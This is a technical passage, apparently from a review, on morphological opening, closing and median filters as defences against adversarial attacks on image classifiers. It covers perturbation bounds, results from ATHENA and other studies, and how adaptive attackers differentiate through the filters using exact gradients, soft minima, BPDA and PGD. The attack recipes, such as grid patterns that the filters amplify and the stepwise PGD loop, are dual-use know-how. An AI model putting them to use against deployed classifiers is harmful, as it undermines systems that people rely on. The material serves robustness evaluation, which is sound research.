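An attacker limited by the L2 norm can exploit this growth. The common L2 budget for CIFAR-10 can darken a whole image by about 2.3 levels. If the attacker darkens only a grid of values spaced three apart, the same budget lowers each by 6.9 levels, and a 3×3 opening then spreads that darkening across an entire flat image, apart from border effects. With a spacing of five and a 5×5 opening, the image darkens by 11.5 levels. Under an L-infinity budget, the grid doesn't make the attack stronger, because the attacker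 could have darkened every pixel by e directly.

An attacker can apply the grid to only part of a smooth area, and the opening then fills in that part to make a dark shape. This doesn't require the whole photograph to be flat, which is rare, or rely on uniform darkening, which may not fool a classifier.

The spacing of the dark pixels has to suit the filter size. If they are four apart, a 3×3 opening doesn't spread them, because every unchanged pixel lies in some 3×3 square without a dark pixel. A grid dense enough for one filter size also works on all larger ones. A spacing of two puts at least one dark pixel into every 2×2, 3×3 and 5×5 square, but it changes a quarter of the region. An attacker who doesn't know the filter size can therefore use this denser grid.

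On a flat region, no pattern spreads further than the matching grid. Wherever the structuring element is placed, opening leaves the darkest pixel under it unchanged, because opening can't brighten a pixel or lower it below the minimum value under a placement that covers it. Anguelov and Plaskitt use this argument in one of their proofs. To darken a whole flat region by e, the attacker must therefore lower at least one pixel in every k×k square by e, and the grid does this with the fewest pixels.

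### Each order of the two filters has a weak side

Closing with a k×k square amplifies bright pixels spaced k apart, just as opening amplifies dark ones. Every k×k square contains one bright pixel, so the dilation brightens the whole region, and the erosion can't undo it.

Each filter also removes the grid that the other spreads, so when an engineer applies both, the first filter determines which grid is amplified. Opening followed by closing removes the bright grid and turns the dark grid into a uniform darkening, which the closing can't reverse. Closing followed by opening removes the dark grid and amplifies the bright one.

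This weakness also exists without a perfect grid. Suppose 4% of the pixels in a long row are dark at random, and the filters use a three-pixel element. According to the formulas of Anguelov and colleagues, 0.02% of the pixels are dark after closing and then opening. If opening comes first, 1.07% are dark, more than fifty times as many. The difference comes from pairs of dark pixels with one or two normal pixels between them. Opening fills the gap with dark values, and the resulting run of three or four dark pixels is wide enough to survive the closing. Random dark pixels still become rarer in either order, so an attacker has to choose their positions to make the filters amplify them.

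A 3×3 median removes the dark and bright grids at all three spacings, because changed pixels are never a majority in any window. At most four of a window's nine pixels are changed at a spacing of two, and at most one at a spacing of three or more. But the median leaves a checkerboard of +e and −e unchanged, because each window contains five pixels that match its centre and four that don't. A 3×3 opening turns the same checkerboard into a uniform −e.

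The table compares the patterns. For closing, exchange bright and dark, and +e and −e.

| Pattern | 2×2 opening | 3×3 opening | 5×5 opening | 3×3 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated bright squares | Removes width 1 | Removes widths 1 and 2 | Removes widths 1 to 4 | Removes widths 1 and 2, trims corners of larger ones |
| Isolated dark squares | No change | No change | No change | Removes widths 1 and 2, trims corners of larger ones |
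| Random +e or −e at every pixel of a flat region | 18.6% of pixels end at +e, the rest at −e | At most 1.8% end at +e | Fewer than one in a million end at +e | About half end at +e |
| Any perturbation up to e on a ramp rising by more than 2e per pixel in both directions | No change | No change | No change | Changes some pixels |
| Dark grid with spacing equal to the filter's width | Changed pixels rise from 25% to 100%, L2 norm doubles | From 11% to 100%, L2 norm triples | From 4% to 100%, L2 norm grows fivefold | Removes the grid |
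| Bright grid with the same spacing | Removes the grid | Removes the grid | Removes the grid | Removes the grid |

### The largest change never grows

In all these examples, the filter leaves no pixel further than e from its original value. For every image and every perturbation, the same limit holds between the filtered attacked image g(x′) and the filtered original g(x), because opening and closing preserve order and commute with adding a constant:

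g(x) − e = g(x − e) ≤ g(x′) ≤ g(x + e) = g(x) + e

The same reasoning works when the limits on darkening and brightening differ. If the attacker's changes lie between −3 and +8, the changes after filtering also lie in that range. An attacker who only darkens pixels can't make the filtered image brighter anywhere.

The proof covers every filter with these two properties, including the median, the mean and any sequence of openings and closings. Mathematicians call such maps topical. Gaubert and Gunawardena, in *The Perron-Frobenius Theorem for Homogeneous, Monotone Functions*, list uses for them in economics, population biology and game theory. *Nonexpansive maps with surjective displacement* (2021) shows that a weaker condition is enough. For an order-preserving map, the largest difference never grows if and only if adding a positive constant to the input raises the output by at most that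 constant. A filter that clips its output to the range 0 to 255 still meets this condition.

Some other cleaning steps can amplify a perturbation. Rounding pixel values to the nearest multiple of 32 preserves their order, but it sends 111 to 96 and 113 to 128, so a difference of 2 levels becomes one of 32. A sharpening filter that triples each pixel and subtracts its left and right neighbours can turn changes of e in those three pixels into a change of 5e in the output.

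The bound can't be tightened for any image or filter size, because brightening every pixel by e makes the filtered image exactly e brighter everywhere. The filter may shrink many perturbations, but it never reduces the worst-case L-infinity change.

### How far the L2 and L0 sizes can grow

The L2 and L0 sizes of the perturbation have looser limits, and they can grow more on an image with structure than on a flat region. For example, if a bright 5×5 block has the value 150 on a background of 100, all nine 3×3 squares that fit inside the block contain its central pixel. If the attacker lowers that pixel to 142, a 3×3 opening lowers the whole block to 142. The number of changed pixels grows from 1 to 25, and the L2 norm grows from 8 to 40.

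A 3×3 opening can multiply a perturbation's L2 norm by at most five. Each output pixel depends only on the 5×5 neighbourhood around it, so changing one input pixel can affect at most 25 outputs. The proof for the L-infinity norm also applies within each neighbourhood, so no output changes by more than the largest input change in its neighbourhood. The sum of squared changes therefore grows by at most a factor of 25, and the L2 norm by at most a factor of five.

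A k×k opening or closing has a neighbourhood with sides of 2k − 1 pixels, so it can increase a perturbation's L0 size at most (2k − 1)²-fold and its L2 norm at most (2k − 1)-fold. The L2 limit is therefore threefold for a 2×2 filter, fivefold for 3×3 and ninefold for 5×5. A larger filter removes wider spots, but it also raises the limits on how much an attacker's perturbation can grow.

### Guarantees that carry over

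For some classifiers, it can be proved that no perturbation within a certain distance of a given image changes the answer. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, explains that such a proof often uses two numbers. The margin m is the difference between the highest class score and the runner-up. The Lipschitz constant K limits how much the scores can change per unit of change in the input. If no score can change by more than K times the largest pixel change, e, an attacker can lower the top score by at most Ke and raise another by at most Ke, so the answer cannot change as long as 2Ke is less than m.

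*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) describes networks whose neurons compute L-infinity distances instead of the usual weighted sums, so that K equals 1. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a margin of 0.1 protects such a network against any perturbation that changes each value by less than 0.05, or about 12.7 levels.

If an opening is placed in front of a classifier with a guarantee of this kind, the guarantee carries over to the complete system at full size. Suppose the classifier gives the same answer for every image within e of g(x), the filtered version of the original image x. An attacker who changes x by at most e can change the filtered image by at most e, so the complete system gives the same answer for every image within e of x.

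*Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) states the general rule for a two-stage system. If the first stage can magnify distances by up to a factor of L, a guaranteed radius of R after that stage becomes R/L at the input. For opening and closing, L is 1 in the L-infinity norm. In the L2 norm, L is 5 for a 3×3 filter, so a guaranteed radius of 0.5 at the filtered image becomes 0.1 at the original image.

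The filter doesn't provide a guarantee by itself. Every opening and closing preserves a uniform brightening of e, so if that change fools the classifier at g(x), it also fools the classifier when added to x before filtering. The classifier must also be correct on the filtered image with a sufficient margin, and a guarantee for the unfiltered original doesn't help.

The filter does restrict the attacker in one way, because the classifier receives only fixed points of the filter, the images that the filter leaves unchanged. The classifier could therefore be safe even when an image within e of g(x) that is not a fixed point would fool it. Proving this would require a separate analysis of the classifier on the fixed points. These include every attacked ramp that is steep enough, and every flat region in which the attacker has brightened or darkened blocks that are at least as wide as the filter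 and far enough apart.

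## Results against attackers who ignore the filter

The best evidence for opening and closing comes from experiments in which the attacker ignores the filter. The largest one that includes both filters is *ATHENA*, in which Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) trained a separate classifier for each of 72 image transformations and tested them all on perturbations computed for a network without any transformation. The most striking result is in the first version of the paper, *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong*. A Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy on handwritten digits to 12.78%. The worst of the 72 classifiers scored 92.83% on the same images, so the opening and closing classifiers scored at least that much.

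### One classifier for each transformation

The digits come from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each is a 28×28 greyscale image with bright strokes on a black background. For each transformation, Meng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on transformed training images. At test time, they applied the same transformation to every image before giving it to the network.

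Five of the transformations are morphological: erosion, dilation, opening, closing and the gradient, which subtracts an erosion from a dilation to outline shapes. The list also includes minimum and maximum filters, which are the same operations as erosion and dilation. The rest include median filtering, JPEG compression, rotations, small shifts and added noise.

The first version of the paper uses nine attacks at three strengths each. They include FGSM, PGD and two close relatives of PGD, the basic iterative method (BIM, in L2 and L-infinity forms) and the momentum iterative method (MIM). DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for a perturbation just large enough to change the answer. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes the pixels that most influence the answer. One-Pixel needs no gradients and, despite its name, changed up to 30 pixels in these tests.

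Most of the 72 classifiers resisted most of these attacks. Only four scored below 70% against PGD with e = 0.1, which is 25.5 grey levels. Larger perturbations did more damage, and Meng and colleagues found 12 classifiers below 70% under FGSM with e = 0.2 and 47 below 50% with e = 0.3. The undefended network scored 28.45% and 11.15% in those two FGSM tests.

The size of the perturbation accounts for much of this difference. The strongest Carlini-Wagner perturbations had an average L2 norm of about 12% of the image's own norm, compared with 84% for the strongest FGSM perturbations. Some images perturbed that heavily may have been too damaged for any defence. In the final version of the paper, an adversarially trained network also kept its error rate below 10% except under strong FGSM and DeepFool attacks.

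### Where opening ranked

Neither version of the paper gives the accuracy of the opening or closing classifier, or the size of the structuring element. An appendix to the first version gives some information about how these classifiers ranked. For each attack, Meng and colleagues ranked the 72 classifiers by accuracy and picked one from the bottom three, one from the middle and one from the top three. They then plotted how each one grouped the attacked digits.

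The table lists their choices. The paper states the order of the plots only for Carlini-Wagner, so the other rows assume the same order.

| Attack | From the bottom three | From the middle | From the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Opening | Pepper noise | Entropy filter |
| BIM, L2 | Minimum filter | Swirl | 180° rotation |
| BIM, L-infinity | Minimum filter | Upward shift | 180° rotation |
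| MIM | Minimum filter | Poisson noise | 180° rotation |
| PGD | Minimum filter | Upward shift | 180° rotation |
| Carlini-Wagner | Minimum filter | Speckle noise | Flip in both directions |
| DeepFool | Reduction to 8 grey levels | Salt noise | Total variation denoising |
| JSMA | Opening | Leftward shift | Noise of varying strength |
| One-Pixel | Maximum filter | 180° rotation | Opening |

The One-Pixel row is consistent with how the filters work. An opening deletes isolated bright pixels on a black background, while a 3×3 maximum filter expands each one to a block of nine. Most classifiers were nearly perfect against this attack, and opening was near the top, so it probably was too. At 30 changed pixels, three classifiers scored below 70%, and the maximum filter was probably one of them.

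Opening did much worse against JSMA. At each strength, at least three classifiers scored below 70%, so opening did too if it was among the three lowest. This is surprising because JSMA also concentrates its changes on selected pixels. The changed pixels may have formed clumps or thickened existing strokes, in which case a small structuring element could fit inside them.

Opening's poor ranking against FGSM is also surprising, because an attack can only brighten the black background and opening removes bright details. The ranking may be poor because FGSM tends to change neighbouring pixels in the same direction. With e = 0.3, a bright clump wide enough to survive the opening is 76.5 levels above the background and could look like a faint extra stroke.

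The minimum filter ranked near the bottom against Carlini-Wagner, but its accuracy was still high, since even the worst classifier scored 92.83%. Classifiers that did well against PGD tended to do well against BIM and MIM, but ranks against unrelated attacks were weakly or even negatively correlated. A good result for opening against One-Pixel is therefore little evidence of how it would do against PGD.

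Closing doesn't appear in any row. Dilation appears only in an illustration with one sample digit per attack. The dilation classifier classified the digit correctly for six attacks, including FGSM and PGD, but six images are too few to estimate its accuracy.

A short search found no test comparing openings or closings of different sizes on attacked images, so the effects of size calculated here from the filter definitions are not directly checked against experiments.

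### Results on small colour photographs

The final version of *ATHENA* adds CIFAR-100, which contains 32×32 colour photographs in 100 classes. Meng and colleagues trained 22 single-transformation classifiers on it, using a much larger network than they used for the digits. The undefended network classified 75.54% of clean images correctly. They measured error rates only on attacked versions of images that this network had classified correctly.

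Under BIM with an L2 budget of 0.05, the error rates of the 22 classifiers ranged from 13.07% to 34.56%. With a budget of 0.5, the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10, they ranged from 27.54% to 85.82%, so the choice of transformation mattered much more at the larger budget. The plots use the same unlabeled symbol for every classifier, so it is impossible to tell from them where any morphological filter fell in this range.

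Choosing one of the 22 classifiers at random for each image gives, on average, the mean of their error rates. In most tests, this mean was lower than the error rate of an adversarially trained network. In one JSMA test, however, it was higher (52.25% versus 50.4%), and more than 69% of the individual classifiers made more errors than the network. Combining the classifiers' outputs reduced the error rate to 34.64%.

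The type of classifier also affects the result. Under BIM with an L-infinity budget of 0.01, about 2.6 levels, error rates ranged from 21% to 80% with one network design and from 20% to 58% with another. Meng and colleagues also trained 71 linear support vector machines, which are simpler classifiers, on transformed MNIST digits. Against the strongest Carlini-Wagner perturbations, only six reached 90% accuracy, whereas all the convolutional networks exceeded it. The filter group that includes the minimum, maximum and median ranked in the top 30% of the support vector machines against every attack, but with convolutional networks the minimum filter was often near the bottom.

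### Earlier tests of related filters

The median filter has a longer history as a defence. In 2017, Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi proposed feature squeezing, a detection method that uses it. Their system classifies the original image and copies altered by simple operations, such as median filtering or reducing the number of colour levels. If the outputs differ too much, it flags the image as adversarial. Adaptive attackers later defeated the method. An entry in the 2017 NIPS competition on adversarial attacks and defences also used median filtering.

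*Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites two earlier works that describe the median filter as particularly effective against L0 attacks, which change few pixels by large amounts. Such perturbations resemble salt-and-pepper noise, which median filters remove well. The same reasoning applies to an opening combined with a closing if the changed pixels are isolated. However, the attacker chooses the positions of these pixels, which are random in salt-and-pepper noise.

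Later work tested other simple operations on existing ImageNet classifiers without retraining them. In *Detecting and Correcting Adversarial Images Using Image Processing Operations*, Nguyen, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2019) selected 1,000 images for each of four networks, all of which the network classified correctly. They counted an image as correctly classified if the correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring answers. They then attacked the images in twelve ways and kept the successful adversarial images. The table shows how many of these images ResNet-18, one of the four networks, still misclassified after each operation.

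| Operation | Clean images (of 1,000) | BIM (of 531) | FGSM (of 451) | Carlini-Wagner (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 531 | 451 | 401 |
| JPEG compression, quality 80 | 29 | 52 | 109 | 59 |
| 3×3 Gaussian blur | 329 | 87 | 95 | 38 |
| 2° rotation | 54 | 72 | 110 | 67 |
| Enlargement by 25% | 35 | 47 | 93 | 45 |

Every operation except JPEG compression at the highest quality setting undid most of the attacks. The blur's result on clean images is hard to reconcile with the others. After blurring, the network misclassified 33% of the clean images but less than 10% of the Carlini-Wagner images, which were made from the same 1,000 pictures. The 33% may therefore overstate how much blurring reduces accuracy on clean images.

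Nguyen and colleagues also combined several versions of each image, made by JPEG compression and scaling, and took the five most frequent labels. This corrected 89.91% of the attacked images and kept 98.12% of the clean ones correct.

Like Xu, Evans and Qi, they also used changes in the network's answers to detect attacks. Their best detector was right 94.20% of the time, but flagging every image would have scored 84%, because 84% of the test images were attacked. With Gaussian blur alone, the best detector reached only 87.38%.

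### A fixed denoising filter on ultrasound images

Dietrich and McShannon (2026) tested a fixed filter on segmentation, in which a network outlines a region instead of naming a class. For *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, they trained a network to outline nodules, or lumps, in the thyroid gland. They measured its accuracy with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by two outlined regions divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect match scores 1.

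The attacker could submit images and see the resulting outlines, but designed the attacks on the unfiltered network. The defence applied a Gaussian blur and then a 3×3 median filter. On 31 test images, an attack that added noise near the nodule's edge reduced the average Dice coefficient from 0.76 to 0.47, and the filters raised it to 0.57, recovering about a third of the loss. A second attack, which altered selected spatial frequencies, reduced the coefficient to 0.65. Filtering raised it to 0.67, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

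The size of the details in each perturbation may explain why the filters recovered so little. The first attack smoothed its noise before adding it, which produced spots several pixels wide. The second attack altered patterns that repeated every 2.5 to 51 pixels. A 3×3 median mainly removes details one or two pixels wide, so much of either perturbation could pass through.

On clean images, filtering reduced the Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap, by only 0.003, which Dietrich and McShannon call negligible, but other measures changed more. The share of the outlined area that was nodule fell from 81% to 76%, while the share of the nodule inside the outline rose from 76% to 81%. The largest error along the outline, ignoring the most extreme 5%, grew from 33 to 41 pixels. Outlines drawn after filtering thus tended to be too large, which was not apparent from the average Dice coefficient.

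### The cost on clean images

Opening and closing can remove details that a classifier needs. Many MNIST strokes are two or three pixels wide, and a 3×3 opening deletes a stroke of width two. A 3×3 closing keeps the stroke but fills dark gaps up to two pixels wide. If the top of a handwritten 4 has such a gap, filling it can make the digit look like a 9.

Small photographs have the same problem. A 3×3 square covers as much of a 32×32 picture as a 21×21 square does of a 224×224 picture. In a 32×32 picture, a bird's legs or a deer's antlers may be one or two pixels wide, so an opening or a closing could remove them.

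The loss of accuracy depends on whether the engineer retrains the network. A network trained on unfiltered images may rely on details that the filter deletes. Filtered images also look different from its training data, even where the filter has removed nothing essential. Retraining lets the network learn from the shapes that remain, although it still can't tell apart two digits that the filter has made identical.

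The digit experiment suggests that retraining can keep the loss of clean accuracy small. Of the 72 retrained classifiers, 71 had more than 98% clean accuracy and the other had 96%, compared with 98.91% for the undefended network. Opening and closing therefore each lowered clean accuracy by at most about three percentage points. A filter that erased many strokes would probably have lowered it more, so the structuring element was probably small. These figures don't show how much a larger element would lower accuracy, or how much opening would lower it on photographs.

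Retraining may improve results under attack as well. Guo and colleagues tested several transformations on ImageNet, including total variation minimisation, which smooths a picture while preserving its main edges, and image quilting, which rebuilds it from patches of clean images. These two worked particularly well when the network had been trained on transformed images. But retraining makes the result harder to interpret, because the classifier has changed as well as the image.

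### Why a perturbation made for one model fails on another

An attacker fits a perturbation to the gradients of one network. A second network trained for the same task has different weights and somewhat different gradients, so the perturbation may not fool it even without a filter. Every defended classifier in *ATHENA* was trained separately from the attacked network, so its accuracy under attack reflects both the transformation and the retraining.

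The 180° rotation helps separate these effects. It moves every pixel but changes no values, so the whole perturbation remains. Yet it seems to have ranked in the top three against both forms of BIM, MIM and PGD. Flipping an image both horizontally and vertically, which is the same operation, was a top performer against Carlini-Wagner. A network trained on upside-down digits is essentially a second digit classifier with its weights arranged differently. On MNIST, training again was apparently enough to defeat most of these attacks, and the minimum filter, which deletes small details, did worse.

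Retraining alone gave less protection on CIFAR-100. Meng and colleagues found that combinations of classifiers trained on rotated images were not effective there, while those trained on images transformed in various ways had much lower error rates. Some transformations probably disrupted the perturbations, which added to the protection from retraining, although the variety itself may also have helped.

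Another CIFAR-100 experiment measured how well perturbations transfer between networks without a filter. The attacker trained a substitute network on up to 5,000 images labelled by the target, then attacked the substitute with BIM. With e = 0.01, only 11.44% of the perturbed images fooled the undefended target. With e = 0.05 (about 13 levels), 72.24% did. A substitute trained on so few images probably differs from its target more than two fully trained networks would differ from each other. Even so, a filtered and retrained classifier can seem robust to small perturbations just because it isn't the network the attacker used.

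Filtering the input of an existing network avoids this problem because the weights stay the same, but a drop in successful attacks still doesn't show that the filter has removed the perturbation. In the ResNet-18 tests, a rotation of only 2° reduced the number of successful BIM images from 531 to 72, fewer than were left after the Gaussian blur. The rotation shifts the perturbation relative to the network's input grid and slightly mixes neighbouring pixels, which was apparently enough to disrupt most of the attacks even though rotation isn't designed to remove noise.

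Attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation are especially easy to disrupt, because they often stop just beyond the decision boundary. DeepFool's overshoot setting pushes the image further past that boundary. At an overshoot of 8, Meng and colleagues found that 28 of the 72 digit classifiers fell below 70% accuracy. When the overshoot was 20, accuracy was below 50% for 65 of them, and the best scored only about 60%. The perturbations were much larger and easier to detect, but the attacker still used no information about the transformations.

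## Attacks that differentiate through the filter

An attacker who knows about an opening filter can include it in the attack and compute how the loss responds to each pixel before filtering. Opening and closing consist of minima and maxima, which have kinks where no derivative exists, but these are a small obstacle for an attacker. The derivative of an opening exists at almost every image and takes little computation, and simple substitutes are available where it gives too little guidance. In *Morphological Network*, Mondal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) report that researchers training networks built from dilations and erosions often avoided gradient-based methods because of such kinks.

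### The derivative records which pixels the filter copied

Opening takes only minima and maxima, so every value in an opened image is copied from the input. The table shows this for a row of six pixels and a two-pixel structuring element, which covers a pixel and its right-hand neighbour. Pixel 6 has no right-hand neighbour, so the erosion there uses only pixel 6.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
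|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 5 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Erosion | 5 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Opening | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Input pixel that the opening copied | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Gradient at the input pixel | g1 + g2 | 0 | g3 | g4 + g5 | 0 | g6 |

Here g1 is the rate at which the network's loss rises when the first filtered pixel gets brighter, g2 is the rate for the second, and so on. Filtered pixels 1 and 2 are both copies of input pixel 1, so a slight increase in that input raises both, and its gradient is g1 + g2. No filtered pixel copies input pixel 2, so brightening it from 9 to 9.1 changes nothing, and its gradient is 0.

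To compute gradients through an opening, software only has to record which input pixel each output pixel copied, as it does for max-pooling, a layer in many image classifiers. *Training morphological neural networks with gradient descent* (Blusseau, 2024) gives the general result for dilation and erosion. At almost every input, the derivative is a matrix with a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere, and its transpose carries gradients back to the input. For the opening in the table, the ones in successive rows are in columns 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 6.

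An opening is an erosion followed by a dilation. The eroded row often contains repeated values, such as the two 4s in the table, which tie for the maximum when the dilation reaches pixel 3. This tie doesn't affect the derivative, because both 4s are copies of the same input pixel. In general, if all the input values around a pixel differ, a small enough change can't alter their order, so the opening continues to copy the same pixels and its derivative exists. The closest values in the input row are one level apart, so the last line of the table is exact as long as every pixel changes by less than half a level.

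Reducing the number of colour levels is much harder to differentiate through than an opening. Rounding makes the output constant over a range of inputs, so the derivative is zero at almost every image and PGD has no direction to follow. An opening only redistributes the gradient, without changing its sum. The entries in the last line of the table always add up to g1 + g2 + g3 + g4 + g5 + g6, because brightening the whole input by one level brightens the whole output by one level.

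Calling OpenCV's opening function also blocks gradients to the original image, because the deep-learning library that runs the classifier can't differentiate through OpenCV's code. The attacker can avoid this by rewriting the filter as two max-pooling steps with a stride of one pixel. Negating the image, pooling it and negating the result gives the erosion, and pooling the eroded image gives the dilation.

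### Zero gradients and ties

PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, so a pixel with zero gradient doesn't move in that step. When all pixel values differ, the opening blocks the gradient at exactly the pixels it darkens. Each output copies a pixel that is the darkest under some placement of the structuring element, and the opening leaves such pixels unchanged.

In a long row of independent random values, an opening blocks the gradient at one third of the pixels with a two-pixel element, half with a three-pixel element, and two thirds with a five-pixel element. In two dimensions, a 2×2 opening blocks it at about 56% of the pixels. On the steep ramps that opening and closing both leave unchanged, the opening doesn't block the gradient at any pixel, so the attacker gets the same gradient as from an unfiltered network at the same image.

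A zero gradient means that tiny changes to a pixel have no effect, but an attacker who relies on it can miss larger changes that do. Input pixel 2 in the table has a zero gradient at its value of 9 because it has no influence while it stays above 5. With a budget of e = 8, the attacker could lower it to 1, which would darken the first two filtered pixels from 5 to 1.

PGD can also be slow. Suppose an attacker wants to brighten a 3×3 block in a flat region by 8 levels, as measured after a 3×3 opening, and the block's nine pixels start at slightly different values just above the background. The opening gives the whole block the value of its darkest pixel, so only that pixel has a nonzero gradient. With steps of 2 levels, PGD raises that pixel once, another becomes the darkest, and the process repeats. Raising all nine pixels takes about 36 steps, compared with 4 if they all moved at once. For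 a 5×5 block and a 5×5 opening, it takes about 100 steps, the full length of a typical PGD run.

Ties are common in photographs because neighbouring pixels often have the same whole-number value, particularly in skies and overexposed areas. PGD's random starting point breaks these ties, but they return as the attack proceeds because many pixels in a flat region end up exactly e above or below their shared original value, the largest change the budget allows.

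When pixels tie, the filter's response depends on which of them change together. If two equal pixels determine a minimum, lowering either one lowers the minimum, but raising the minimum requires raising both. Blusseau handles such points with the Bouligand derivative, which describes the response in each direction separately and need not be linear. On a perfectly flat region, for instance, the change in the opened image is the opening of the change in the input. Software must return a single gradient, so it usually picks one of the tied pixels or divides the gradient among them. Either choice can lead to a step that has no effect.

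More steps and more random restarts solve much of this. Each restart begins with the pixel values ranked differently, so the opening copies different pixels and other parts of the image receive gradients. This takes more computing time, but Athalye and colleagues, who ran between 100 and 10,000 steps in their own attacks, point out that a defence isn't more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

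### Soft minima and maxima

Another remedy is to replace the minimum and maximum with smooth functions that give every pixel under the element some of the gradient. Mondal and colleagues use a standard pair when they train their morphological networks. For values x₁ to xₙ, they are

soft maximum = T · log(exp(x₁/T) + … + exp(xₙ/T))

soft minimum = −T · log(exp(−x₁/T) + … + exp(−xₙ/T))

The temperature T sets the amount of smoothing. As T approaches zero, the two functions approach the ordinary maximum and minimum, respectively. Mondal and colleagues use the inverse of T, which they call hardness.

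The first two pixels of the example have values 5 and 9. At T = 1, their soft minimum is 4.98, and the brighter pixel receives 1.8% of the gradient. At T = 4, the brighter pixel receives 27%, but the soft minimum falls to 3.75, well below the true minimum of 5. A high temperature therefore gives the attacker more gradient information, but from a less accurate copy of the filter. For a 3×3 square, each soft step is off by at most T ln 9, or about 2.2T. The errors of the two steps have opposite signs, so a soft opening stays within 2.2T of the real one.

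An attacker can start with a temperature of several grey levels and lower it during the attack. How much this helps against an opening is uncertain. Blusseau remarks that smooth versions haven't removed all the difficulties of training morphological networks. But training is harder because it has to adjust the filter's weights, which a fixed input filter doesn't have.

### BPDA with the identity

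The simplest substitute ignores the filter when computing gradients. BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues introduced, runs the real defence forwards and a differentiable approximation backwards. A cleaning filter is supposed to return an image close to its input, so they approximate it with the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. The gradient at the original pixels is then

∇ₓ L(h(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(h(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x)

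For the row in the table, this returns g1 through g6 in place of the exact gradients. The attack can now change every pixel at every step. The attacker who wants to brighten the 3×3 block needs only four steps if the network's gradient is positive at all nine pixels.

BPDA must keep the real filter in the forward pass and use the approximation only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another. Each BPDA step is somewhat inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps.

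BPDA with the identity as its backward pass misses any amplification by the filter. For example, if the centre of a bright 5×5 block is darkened, a 3×3 opening spreads the dark value over the whole block. The exact gradient at the centre is then the sum of 25 terms, from which the attacker can see that the pixel is unusually powerful, but BPDA with the identity returns only the centre's own term. This matters most under an L2 or L0 budget, where the attacker has to decide which pixels are worth changing. The identity is also a poor approximation when the filter deletes whole strokes or lines, because the filtered image is no longer close to the original. A careful evaluator would therefore try both the exact derivative and the identity.

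### PGD with the filter inside the loop

Only two steps of PGD change when the attacker includes the filter. With the notation used so far, the attack runs as follows:

1. Choose a random image x′ within e of the original image x.
2. Apply the real filter to get z = g(x′).
3. Run the classifier on z and compute the gradient v of the loss L(h(z), y) at each filtered pixel.
4. Convert v into a gradient d for the unfiltered pixels. With the exact derivative, add each entry of v to the pixel that the filter copied. With a soft filter, use the derivative of the soft version at x′. With the identity, set d = v.
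5. Replace x′ with x′ + α · sign(d), then clip every value to within e of x and to the range from 0 to 255.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, and keep any x′ whose filtered version the classifier gets wrong.

The budget limits x′, the image the attacker submits, not the filtered image z. The attacker then rounds x′ to whole grey levels and tests it again. Rounding changes each pixel value by at most half a level, so it also changes each filtered value by at most half a level.

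Evaluators don't need to write much of this code themselves. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes a software toolbox with a BPDA wrapper, which they can set to use the identity with one short line of code. The toolbox also includes a ready-made median filter defence.

### Feature squeezing and its median filter

The closest published test to an attack on an opening filter targeted feature squeezing, the detection method that compares the classifier's outputs for an image and its altered copies. Its designers, Xu, Evans and Qi, reported that against attackers unaware of the method, the detector was right 99.74% of the time on a test set made with FGSM and JSMA. With squeezing alone, the classifier correctly recognised 84% to 100% of the adversarial images.

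In 2017, He, Wei and colleagues attacked the defense with full knowledge of it in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They sampled 100 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, discarded those the classifier already got wrong, and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to search for the smallest perturbation that worked. They included the median filter in the model that the attack differentiated, and wrote their own version of the filter because their deep-learning library had none.

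The attack succeeded on every image in all the defended settings below. The table gives the average L2 norm of the perturbations, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| 2×2 median filter | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| 3×3 median filter | 1.29 | not tested |
| 5×5 median filter | 0.612 | not tested |
| Fewer colour levels (2 on MNIST, 8 per channel on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
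| Complete detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter gave almost no protection. The attacker needed slightly smaller perturbations with the filter than without it on CIFAR-10, and also on MNIST with a 3×3 window. A 5×5 window on MNIST more than halved the required perturbation, probably because it erases so much of a thin digit that the remaining shape is hard to classify.

Reducing the number of colour levels made attacks harder. On CIFAR-10, however, the complete detector could be defeated with smaller perturbations than this component alone. An attack on the complete detector has to satisfy more conditions, so it shouldn't be easier, and the attack on the component probably missed smaller perturbations that would have worked. This is plausible because He and colleagues computed no gradient through the colour reduction. They ran an attack many times from random starting points and checked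 whether the images it produced along the way still fooled the classifier after the reduction.

The detector's score measures disagreement between the outputs, and a higher score makes an image more suspicious. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial images that defeated the complete detector averaged 0.168, lower than the 0.225 average for the original images.

### Other filters inside the attack

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose designers all claimed security against white-box attackers without proving it. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defence leaves attackers without useful gradients. The gradients may be missing or wrong, vary with random choices made at test time, or shrink or grow uncontrollably in a very long computation. New attacks defeated six of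 these seven defences completely and one partially.

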